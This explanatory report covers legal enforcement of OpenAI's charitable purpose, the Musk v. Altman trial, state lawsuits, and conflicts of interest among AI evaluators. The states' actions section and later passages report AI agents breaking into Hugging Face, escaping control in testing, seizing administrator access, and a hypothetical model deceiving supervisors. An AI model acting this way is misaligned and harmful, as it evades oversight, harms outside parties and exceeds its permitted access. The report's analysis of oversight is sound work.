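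A PBC's shareholders have a separate right to sue if its directors fail to balance profit with the stated public benefit. Under Delaware law, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares, which would be worth about $17 billion at OpenAI Group's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. If the company lists on a stock exchange, $2 million worth will be enough. A listing would therefore let many more shareholders sue, although most of them would care mainly about the share price.

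### What a court or the IRS can order

The table sets out the main remedies. The American column follows Californian law where the states differ.

| Remedy | Effect | Who can seek or impose it in the US | Who can seek or impose it in England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injunction | Makes the charity or its directors stop or do something | Attorney general, the charity, a director or officer, a relator, or someone with a contractual or property interest | Attorney General or Charity Commission; trustees and other interested people usually need permission |
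| Removal of directors | Takes them off the board | Attorney general or a fellow director, through a court | The Commission itself, after opening an inquiry and finding serious problems, or a court |
| Repayment | Returns money or property to the charity | The same people as for an injunction; the IRS can add pressure by taxing the insider | The same people as for an injunction |
| Loss of tax exemption | Ends the charity's tax benefits | The IRS, for federal tax | The tax authority |

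Loss of tax exemption is the bluntest remedy because it punishes the charity rather than the directors responsible. If the OpenAI Foundation lost its exemption and then sold shares at a gain of $10 billion, it could owe about $2.1 billion in federal tax at the corporate rate, money it could no longer spend on disease research.

A court is also reluctant to cancel deals that involve outsiders. Under section 5142, it can cancel a contract only if every party is part of the lawsuit, nobody gave value in good faith without knowing of the charitable restriction, and cancellation would be fair. An investor who bought OpenAI shares after the attorneys general had declined to object would have a good argument for keeping them.

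California's attorney general has ten years to bring most actions to recover charitable assets, while private plaintiffs usually have much less time.

### Musk v. Altman

The best-known attempt to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose came from a donor, Elon Musk, who gave the nonprofit $38 million in its early years and left its board in February 2018. He sued in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case, and filed another in federal court that August.

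Musk claimed that his donations had created a charitable trust, and that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had breached it by moving the nonprofit's intellectual property and employees into a for-profit company. He also claimed that they had unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft had aided and abetted the breach.

Musk asked for $150 billion in damages and the unwinding of OpenAI's for-profit structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). He wanted the damages to go to OpenAI's charity, the OpenAI Foundation, rather than to himself, and he wanted Altman off the board (Associated Press, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). If OpenAI Group had paid the full amount, the Foundation's 26% stake in it would have lost about $39 billion in value, leaving the Foundation about $111 billion better off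 at the other shareholders' expense.

#### The evidence

The three-week trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. The fullest account is in Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026).

Musk relied heavily on text messages from 2015. When Altman asked him for $30 million over five years, Musk replied that they should discuss governance, because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later, Altman described a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it widely. Musk's lawyers argued that these exchanges made his funding conditional.

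They then argued that deals with Microsoft worth $13 billion in total had stripped the nonprofit of meaningful resources, while Brockman acquired a stake worth $30 billion. They also pointed to Altman's holdings in companies that did business with OpenAI, and to the board's complaint, when it dismissed him, that he had not been candid. Toner and McCauley testified about the dismissal.

OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. By 2017 the founders were arguing about how to raise billions of dollars and whether Musk would have "unilateral control" over a for-profit company. The defendants said that Musk had sued because he failed to get that control and now ran a competitor, xAI. They also argued that his donations were not specific enough to create a trust and that OpenAI had spent them years before.

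Defence lawyers repeatedly mentioned the nonprofit's stake in the company, then worth roughly $200 billion. The stake is a good answer to the claim that the charity ended up with nothing, but it does not settle whether anyone committed a breach of trust. A trustee who puts trust money into a forbidden investment commits a breach even if the investment pays off.

#### The verdict

On 18 May a nine-member jury found unanimously, after less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. He filed the federal case in August 2024, so the three-year limit on the trust claim reached back only to August 2021. Musk said he had not realised there was a breach until late 2022, when he learned of Microsoft's $10 billion investment. But OpenAI had announced its for-profit partnership in 2019, and Musk's lawyers told the jury that the trouble began within months of his departure. The long history of wrongdoing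 they described made it harder to believe that he had discovered it so late.

The jury's verdict was advisory, so the final decision belonged to the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She accepted the verdict the same day and dismissed the claims from the bench, saying she would follow with a brief written ruling. According to Field (2026), the jury found that two claims had been filed too late, and the claim against Microsoft failed because it depended on one of them.

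Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because the date by which Musk should have known about the alleged breach is a question of fact, and appeal courts seldom overturn factual findings supported by substantial evidence.

The trial therefore did not decide:

- whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust;
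- whether Altman and Brockman breached such a trust, if it existed;
- whether either of them unjustly enriched himself;
- whether Microsoft knowingly helped with a breach;
- whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival should have barred his claims anyway.

It also did not decide whether the terms of the 2025 recapitalisation were fair to the charity. Gonzalez Rogers excluded most of the evidence and argument about AI safety because the case concerned a trust, not whether AI might damage humanity. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Weighs in on a Possible Appeal by Elon Musk*, doubted that the courts would ever reach the substantive issues in Musk's case.

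A court could still decide these questions in a case brought by a state. The verdict does not bind California's attorney general, who was not a party, and the ten-year limit could allow a challenge to what happened in 2019 until 2029. Such a challenge would be awkward because California decided not to object to the recapitalisation, though it reserved its rights in case OpenAI's information proved wrong.

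#### A donor as the public's champion

Neither California nor Delaware had joined Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The California attorney general's office declined in April 2025, saying it did not see how the suit served the state's public interest (Mathew, 2025, *California attorney general declines to join Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI*). Delaware told the court about its own investigation in a brief submitted as an outside party (Law360, 2025, *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move*). Musk welcomed Delaware's interest but argued that it came too late (Mealey's, *Musk Says Delaware’s Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late*).

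Three weeks before the trial, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

Musk's lawsuit shows both the value and the danger of letting donors sue. It made public some documents and testimony that no regulator had published, including the list of Altman's investments. But Musk was also building a for-profit AI company in what the judge called "the exact space", and stood to gain if the lawsuit slowed OpenAI down. Courts could allow donors to sue and limit that danger, for instance by requiring any money recovered to go to the charity, as Musk's request for damages already did, and by letting the attorney general take over the case.

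### The states' actions in 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, several states began investigating the company. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena that expressly covered the OpenAI Foundation and its board members. California opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). Delaware's Department of Justice had served its own investigative subpoena by early November, a year after it cleared the restructuring (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

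An investigative subpoena is a demand for information, not an accusation of lawbreaking. Delaware's subpoena still matters because the state's attorney general supervises the Foundation as a Delaware charity and could use the information to check whether the promises made in 2025 are working.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that it had them under control. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In one attack, its agents obtained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems.

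Bonta also accuses OpenAI of thwarting the investigation. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

#### Why the complaint does not rely on charity law

The complaint's first page cites two laws, neither of them about charities. One is California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The other lets public authorities act against a public nuisance, a condition that harms or endangers a whole community. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices he calls risky. The complaint also asks for civil penalties.

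These laws suit the facts better than charity law, which mainly protects a charity and its purpose from the people in charge. The victims of a cyberattack are outsiders. To win a charity case, Bonta would probably have to show that the Foundation's directors were disloyal or careless, and courts give directors considerable room for honest mistakes. To prove deception, he can compare what OpenAI told the public about its safeguards with what it did.

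The remedies differ too. In a charity case, a court could remove directors or order money returned to the Foundation, but neither would directly make a test environment secure. An order against a nuisance could require better monitoring or stop certain experiments until OpenAI fixed the problem.

Civil penalties under the unfair competition law can be up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. If each of the 80 losses of control were one violation, the maximum would be about $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If a court instead counted one violation for each of a million misled users, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Any penalty the Foundation paid would come out of charitable assets, so the official responsible for protecting those assets has reason to seek penalties from the company instead.

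States that have no role in supervising OpenAI's charity use the same tools. The Florida Attorney General has sued over ChatGPT's alleged harm to users under that state's deceptive practices law, also calls the product a public nuisance, and wants to hold Altman personally liable. Florida had few other options. California's attorney general had more, because he has special powers over charitable assets and a year-old safety agreement with OpenAI. But when a safety failure happened, he relied on laws that would apply equally to a company not controlled by a charity.

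That suggests charity law is a poor tool for dealing with a dangerous experiment once it has gone wrong, but the charity powers could still be useful. A claim under the unfair competition law can be based on violations of other laws, so charity rules could still enter the case. Evidence about what the Safety and Security Committee knew could also support a separate action against the directors.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. He also said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the accusation of stonewalling. The point about other laboratories is a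 fair argument for industry-wide rules, but a weaker defence against the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards.

### The Alan Turing Institute and the Charity Commission

In England, charity staff can take concerns to a specialist regulator, the Charity Commission, without needing legal standing. A group of employees at the Alan Turing Institute did so in 2025, when they filed a whistleblowing complaint. They accused the institute's leaders of misusing public money and presiding over a toxic culture, and said that the trustees had failed to provide strategic direction or hold anyone to account. They also warned that the institute might collapse if it lost its government funding.

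In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to the institute's chair, Doug Gurr, that it should concentrate on defence and national security, and suggested a change of leadership. He also threatened its funding, saying that the government could review its 2024 agreement to give the institute £100 million over five years.

In August, the Commission said publicly that it was assessing the concerns to decide whether it had any role as regulator. The most visible early outcome was a change of chief executive rather than a regulatory finding. Jean Innes announced in September that she would step down from the post. Gurr later told the BBC that an outside investigation had found no substance in the whistleblowers' accusations.

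Like any funder, a government may attach conditions to its grants. But under the Commission's guidance on charities' independence from the state, a charity cannot exist to carry out a government's policies or directions, and its trustees must decide for themselves what best serves its purposes. The Turing Institute's trustees could lawfully move towards defence work if they concluded that it was within the institute's purposes and better than the alternatives, but not merely because a minister told them to.

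In practice these two decisions can look the same. An institute that depends on a grant averaging £20 million a year has an interest in keeping it, so trustees who give in to a minister can nearly always say they were protecting the charity. The best evidence of independence would be minutes showing that they considered other funders, a smaller institute, or limiting defence to part of the work. Defence research also raises a difficulty because English law expects a research charity to disseminate its findings, and some of this work would have to stay secret.

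The Commission's independence from ministers matters in cases like this, where a minister is putting pressure on the charity. An American state attorney general would face a similar problem if the state were a charity's largest funder.

The Commission has an advantage over the American system because it can hear about trouble early and respond in proportion. It can write to trustees, give formal advice, issue an official warning or open a statutory inquiry, and most cases end well before an inquiry. But complainants cannot force a stronger response, and anyone who wants to go to court about how a charity is run usually needs permission from the Commission or a judge. English staff therefore have an easier way to complain than American staff, but not much more power to insist on a result.

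### Whether enforcement is too weak

Critics of the American system can put their case as an argument with four premises:

1. Charity supervisors have too few staff to check most charities.
2. The main supervisors are politicians, who may put other interests ahead of the charity's.
3. Secrecy hides much of the evidence from the public, and sometimes from the supervisors.
4. A large AI company can outlast its supervisors or make strong remedies too costly to use.

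If all four are true, a charity that controls a powerful AI company can expect to get away with a serious breach.

*State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott and colleagues, 2016) counted about 355 full-time staff in state charity offices across the country. If all of them had worked in California, each would have been responsible for about 380 of the 135,000 charities on that state's register. In OpenAI's case, Delaware hired its own lawyers and an investment bank, so a shortage of staff was not the main obstacle. The shortage matters more for the oversight of small AI charities. A charity that tests AI systems on a budget of $5 million could break its own conflict-of-interest policy for years before any official looked at its minutes.

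Politics can both strengthen and weaken enforcement. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are elected, and both states want to keep OpenAI. The California Attorney General listed a commitment to remain in the state among the concessions won in 2025, although this has no obvious benefit for the charity's beneficiaries. In the Delaware Office of the Governor's *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025), the governor celebrated the company's choice of Delaware as its "corporate home" on the day the deal closed. The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025) said the agreement reinforced Delaware's leading position in corporate governance.

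None of this shows that either attorney general gave way to please the company, and an elected official can also win votes by suing it. A year after the deal, one had sued OpenAI and the other had subpoenaed it. The greater danger may be that enforcement depends on publicity, since an attack on a well-known company brings lawsuits while a charity that slowly neglects its purpose may go unnoticed.

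Secrecy is a more serious problem. The public has seen neither a valuation of what OpenAI's nonprofit gave up nor the contract that defines its safety committee's powers. Some of this confidentiality is justified, because a company will hand over trade secrets more readily if the state does not publish them. But if Bonta's complaint is accurate, OpenAI also withheld information from the state. The state cannot judge whether the charity's board dealt with incidents properly if it does not know how many there were.

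An attorney general's bargaining power depends on timing. Before a restructuring, delay hurts the company. Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024) noted that Delaware could in theory challenge OpenAI's plan while billions of dollars of investment depended on it. By January 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta was also asking how the company would transfer assets out of its nonprofit, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025). After the deal closes, bargaining power shifts to the company, because new investors have paid for their shares and a court order that wrecked the company would also wreck the charity's largest asset.

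The best reply to the critics is what the attorneys general achieved while delay still hurt OpenAI. OpenAI gave up its plan to leave the nonprofit with no more control than any other minority shareholder. The nonprofit received 26% of the company, compared with the 9% to 19% implied by earlier press reports. OpenAI also promised the state advance notice of major governance changes, according to the Delaware Attorney General's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general won these concessions without going to trial, which a weak supervisor could not have done.

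But the states had this leverage because the company needed something from them. It does not show that the same officials can make the Foundation's board use its powers when there is no deal to approve. The planned stock market listing may be the last comparable opportunity, and the states would have less leverage then because the MOU does not require their consent to the listing. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition whose letter the Economic Security Project publicised, has asked Bonta to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before the listing and to check whether the Foundation is keeping its commitments.

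That request is sensible, and the states could go further by asking for a permanent independent monitor with access to the safety committee's records. If the Foundation agreed to pay for an annual review, a generous budget of $5 million would be about 0.003% of its assets, and California could find out what the committee knew without waiting for another cyberattack.

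## Research institutes that depend on the companies they study

A research institute can lose its independence without anyone breaking a legally enforceable rule. An institute is independent of a funder if the funder cannot change the institute's findings by giving or withholding something the institute needs. Having independent directors does not guarantee this, because a board with no ties to a company may still run an institute that could not survive without that company's help.

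Suppose the imaginary testing charity has nine directors, none of whom has worked for an AI company or owns shares in one. One developer provides $3 million of the charity's $5 million budget, lets the charity's staff test its unreleased models and hires two of the charity's researchers every year. No director has a conflict of interest, so nobody has to leave the room when the board discusses a damaging report on the developer's newest model. But all nine know that the charity might have to dismiss half its staff if the developer took offence and withdrew its funding.

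Refusing the developer's money would solve only part of the problem. The charity would still need the developer's permission to see unreleased models, and its researchers might still hope to work for it.

### What charity law leaves open

Charity law does little to address a research institute's dependence on the companies it studies. Conflict-of-interest rules cover directors' interests, not the charity's own need for money. The limit on private benefit would matter if the charity worked mainly for a developer's advantage, but probably not if it only softened a few sentences in its reports.

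The American test for public charities does not prevent such dependence either. A company's donations count as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support over five years. If a charity receives $5 million a year, with $3 million from a developer and $2 million from small donors and other public charities, it can count $2.1 million, or 42%, as public support. The test requires only a third. The charity also does not have to name the developer publicly.

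These institutes therefore rely mainly on voluntary policies to manage conflicts of interest. In January 2025, a dispute arose over a mathematics benchmark after a charity took a company's money without a clear policy on disclosure.

### FrontierMath

In 2024 Epoch AI had more than 60 mathematicians write original problems for FrontierMath, a benchmark on which the best models of the time solved about 2% of the problems. OpenAI paid for the work, and its contract barred Epoch from disclosing the funding until around the launch of OpenAI's o3 model. Epoch first acknowledged the funding in a revision of its paper on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%.

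Many of the mathematicians did not know about OpenAI's role. After a contractor complained on the forum LessWrong, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted there that Epoch had not named OpenAI to contributors and had told only some of them that an AI company was funding the project. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them.

OpenAI also owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on them. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the o3 score was honest but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it. This does not show that OpenAI cheated, because Epoch used a different set of problems and OpenAI may have used a different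 version of the model with more computing power.

Epoch made two useful changes. It promised to tell future contributors from the start who was paying, who would see their work and how the funder would use it. It also set aside 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. If a model solved 40% of the other problems but only 10% of those 50, the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The second change is more valuable because outsiders no longer have to rely entirely on a verbal promise.

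The contributors lost the chance to decide whether they wanted to work for OpenAI, and for several weeks readers of the benchmark could not take its funder into account. Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused the problems or that Epoch broke charity law.

### The evaluators' written policies

METR refuses money from the companies it studies. Transluce may accept it, even as payment for an evaluation, but must disclose the money and require the developer to do the same. Transluce had not carried out any paid evaluations by November 2026, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*.

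Both belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. In December 2025 the forum published AEF-1, a standard with a checklist that evaluators can complete for each evaluation. The forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), added broader conditions for evaluators working inside companies.

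| | METR | Transluce | AI Evaluator Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment by developers | Refuses money but uses free tokens | Allows it with disclosure | Letter: no reward that depends on the findings, and no other significant business |
| Staff shareholdings | Mitigates conflicts where possible | Recuses anyone with a significant stake in the developer under test | AEF-1: disclosure of potential conflicts |
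| Control of publication | Companies approved the release of their non-public information in a 2026 report | Refuses funding that gives the funder editorial control | Letter: the evaluator keeps full editorial control, subject to limited redactions |
| Disclosure | Reports conflicts it could not mitigate | Publishes the share of revenue from developers and their employees | AEF-1: a checklist for each evaluation |

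The 2026 report in the table is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wrote a private report for each participating company, and the companies then approved which non-public information it could disclose. This limits even an evaluator that takes no money, because a company that cannot edit a conclusion may still be able to remove the evidence that would persuade readers of it.

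AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes the auditing of AI companies, accepts some money that METR would refuse. When AVERI launched in January 2026, Fortune reported that its donors included current and former employees of leading AI companies, though not executives.

METR's policy has a sensible general test for conflicts of interest that no list anticipates. METR asks staff to write down the full details of a potential conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. The test's weakness is that METR's own staff have to imagine the outsider's reaction.

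### Gaps in AEF-1

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the most detailed criticism of the forum's standard, AEF-1. The standard asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". An evaluator who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

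Two METR checklists have omitted contributors' ties to the companies covered. One person who worked on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still no. METR disclosed the job talks separately, which the checklist did not require. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and contributed to a report that covered OpenAI, and that report's checklist does not mention his recent employment.

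A rule that barred all recent company employees from evaluations would be too strict, because few people who have not worked for a developer understand how developers train and monitor their models. Requiring evaluators to disclose past jobs instead would keep that expertise available. The forum could reasonably require recusal when an evaluator is discussing a job with the company being evaluated. An evaluator who expects to quadruple their salary there has an obvious reason not to annoy the company, and a colleague can usually take over.

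Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 bars a developer from controlling its own evaluator but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling that evaluator. OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, although the evaluator would have to disclose any stake OpenAI held. Transluce's minimum recusal rule has a similar gap, because a researcher with a large stake in Anthropic would not automatically have to step aside from an evaluation of OpenAI.

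Personal ties are harder to cover with a checklist. AEF-1 has no specific prompt that would require an evaluator to disclose giving shares in the company to a sister who still works there. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

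The examples show that the checklist misses important ties, but not that any evaluator changed a finding, so Bak-Coleman goes too far in calling the evaluations "clearly captured". Longer disclosures alone may not solve the problem, though. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, reviewed evidence that advisers who disclose a conflict can feel freer to give biased advice, while the people they advise generally don't discount it enough. This evidence concerns advice to individuals, and readers of an AI evaluation may be more sceptical, but it is still a good reason to prefer recusal to disclosure when recusal is easy.

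### Assessors inside OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Sam Altman promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Not all four institutes are charities. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is a company with outside investors. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, began as a project under a charity's sponsorship but said in 2024 that it planned to become a public benefit corporation. Apollo also offers a monitoring product.

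Transluce's agreement covers a six-week pilot starting in early December. The table compares the terms Transluce has published with the minimum conditions in the forum's letter.

| Subject | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | Forum's minimum condition |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | No reward that depends on the findings |
| Access | A handful of models, with selected tests and records; OpenAI decides on further requests | Equivalent to that of highly privileged employees |
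| Redactions | OpenAI may request them for intellectual property and other non-public information | Temporary, and only to protect critical interests such as security and privacy |
| Internal-only models | No publication of results | Public release of findings, subject only to the permitted redactions |
| Appeals | OpenAI's executives and then the SSC, or the SSC directly | Prompt and unfiltered communication with boards and other oversight bodies |

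The pilot meets the forum's conditions on payment and appeals but not the one on access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, but it will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Readers can then distinguish a test that found no problems from one that Transluce could not run.

Transluce also needs OpenAI's approval for every member of its team. OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are reasonable concerns when outsiders will handle unreleased models. But it could also use this power to keep out an effective critic. Transluce could reduce this risk by reporting how many people OpenAI rejected and on which of the three grounds, without naming them.

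The redaction right is broad because almost everything an assessor learns inside a company is non-public. Transluce keeps editorial control and may say publicly if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo's redaction terms are somewhat better. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement from Apollo that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable.

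#### Models that only OpenAI uses

The most serious restriction is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. If Transluce found that such a model deceived its supervisors in 3% of tests, it could not tell the public. OpenAI's best-known safety failure, in which agents attacked Hugging Face, happened during an internal evaluation, the kind of setting the ban covers.

Secrecy has some justification because details of an unreleased model could help competitors, and a description of its weaknesses could help attackers. A limited right to redact such details would protect against both risks, so OpenAI does not need to suppress every result about a model.

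The SSC is a partial remedy, since Transluce will give it the complete, unredacted findings. This could be the most useful part of the agreement, because the committee would not have to rely on managers to tell it about the problem. But the public would still have to trust the committee to act on findings that nobody else outside the company could see.

#### The next agreement

Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details. Transluce could therefore be writing its first report while negotiating access for the second. This can create pressure even without payment, because OpenAI can respond to a harsh first report by offering narrower access next time and citing security or staff time as the reason.

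Bak-Coleman says that AEF-1 cannot deal with this kind of pressure. A better contract could do so by committing OpenAI to the scope and dates of the second assessment before it sees the first report, and by letting it withdraw only for reasons that the SSC has approved. In its letter, the forum asks for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding, but Transluce's published terms include no such protection.

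#### OpenAI's reasons and the critics

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. A company has good reason to begin with a pilot, since a leak of a new model's weights could not be reversed.

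Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None of the assessors has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo's terms require it to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

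This rule weakens the main advantage of working inside a company. An employee who fears that managers are ignoring a danger is unlikely to raise it if those managers will be told about the conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This requirement protects readers from office gossip, and Apollo may say publicly when OpenAI declines to confirm something, but OpenAI can still delay or block an accurate account of what its staff believe.

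*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Transluce's six weeks fall well short of continuous assessment. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). Apollo has worked with OpenAI before, testing methods to stop models from scheming. That experience should help, but Apollo may now have to judge safeguards that its earlier advice helped to shape.

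Anthropic's programme puts its evaluator in a similar position. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company brought six METR employees into its offices in October and kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Gyges argues that METR, with about 35 employees, is too small to check a company with thousands, and that Anthropic could simply remove it. The size comparison is unfair because six people can do a useful job on one narrow question, but the objection that Anthropic could remove METR is much stronger.

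Mowshowitz's verdict on OpenAI's agreements is fair. They are a voluntary improvement with credible partners, but they do not fulfil Altman's promise.

#### Goodfire's position

Goodfire has different ties from the charities. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Its work in the programme will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

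If Anthropic still owned 2% of Goodfire, a $5 billion sale to OpenAI, which Goodfire had been assessing, would bring Anthropic $100 million. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which is some evidence that its founders value their independence. But its investors can hope for another offer, and an owner who wants to sell has a reason to keep a likely buyer happy. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which may help when staff move between the organisations. The protocols would have to cover investments and takeovers to deal with Goodfire's main conflict.

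### Donors whose wealth is in AI companies

An evaluator that refuses company money may still depend on donations from people whose wealth comes from the company. In the year to December 2025, Transluce received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations from their personal holdings.

METR would now refuse those gifts and, according to its *Why donate?*, any that such employees direct others to make. In an older post, METR's founder, writing as elizabethbarnes, said METR was open to donations from company employees if the donations made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. Transluce's 38% would have met the first condition.

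Both organisations' rules depend on where a donor works at the time of the gift. If an Anthropic researcher with $20 million in shares resigned in June and gave Transluce $1 million in July, the gift would not count towards the 32%, even though the donor's wealth would still depend on Anthropic. Asking donors whether AI shares make up a large part of their wealth would be a better test, at least for gifts large enough to affect the budget.

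The same wealth also reaches evaluators less directly, through foundations. Coefficient Giving, which has provided nearly all of Epoch AI's disclosed funding, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic, according to Gyges. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic. METR has mostly cut its ties to Coefficient Giving but recently received $10 million through a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the research organisation RAND. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving always meant the money for METR but admits having no proof.

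METR's listed supporters also include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences. Jaan Tallinn, the fund's main backer, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, also invested in that round. METR takes no money from AI companies, but some of its support comes from people who have invested in one.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, asks how people would react if investors in BP and Shell funded the charities that checked oil companies. The comparison is uncomfortable, but it leaves out why many donors to AI evaluators give. Some invested in Anthropic because they were worried about AI, and an employee who pays for an outside check on their employer may want it to be tough. A funder who wanted flattering results would probably not give unrestricted grants to researchers known for publishing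 alarming ones.

A donor with good motives can still have a financial interest in the company being studied. If a critical report reduced Anthropic's value by 1%, a donor with $1 billion in its shares would lose $10 million, the same amount as the grant METR received through RAND. Some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, so they would not lose the money personally. The vehicle would still have less to give away, and its managers would know that the report had caused the loss.

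These donations can also bias an evaluator against a company. Transluce, which is about to assess OpenAI, received nearly a third of its 2025 revenue from employees of OpenAI's closest rival, and those donors might not object to a harsh report. Transluce's policy requires it to disclose such funding with its findings, which is more useful here than a general statement of independence.

Grants from a company's own foundation should count as company money if the same people control both. Transluce has this rule in its policy, with the OpenAI Foundation as an example. Because the Foundation and OpenAI Group share most of their directors, an evaluator that refused the company's money but accepted the Foundation's would gain very little independence. As the Foundation's grants grow, other evaluators will need a similar rule.

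### The evidence from medicine

The best measurements of how company funding affects research come from medicine. Andreas Lundh and colleagues published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* in 2017 for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. They combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

Sponsored studies were 27% more likely than independent studies to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would report favourable results and 67 would reach favourable conclusions. The evidence on harmful side effects was too uncertain to show a difference.

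Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard measures of bias, and better on blinding, which keeps patients or researchers from knowing who received the treatment, so careless methods do not explain the gap. But the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed less often with their results. Companies can also influence a study before it begins, for example by choosing a weak treatment as the comparison. The review cannot rule out that companies sponsor products that are more likely to work.

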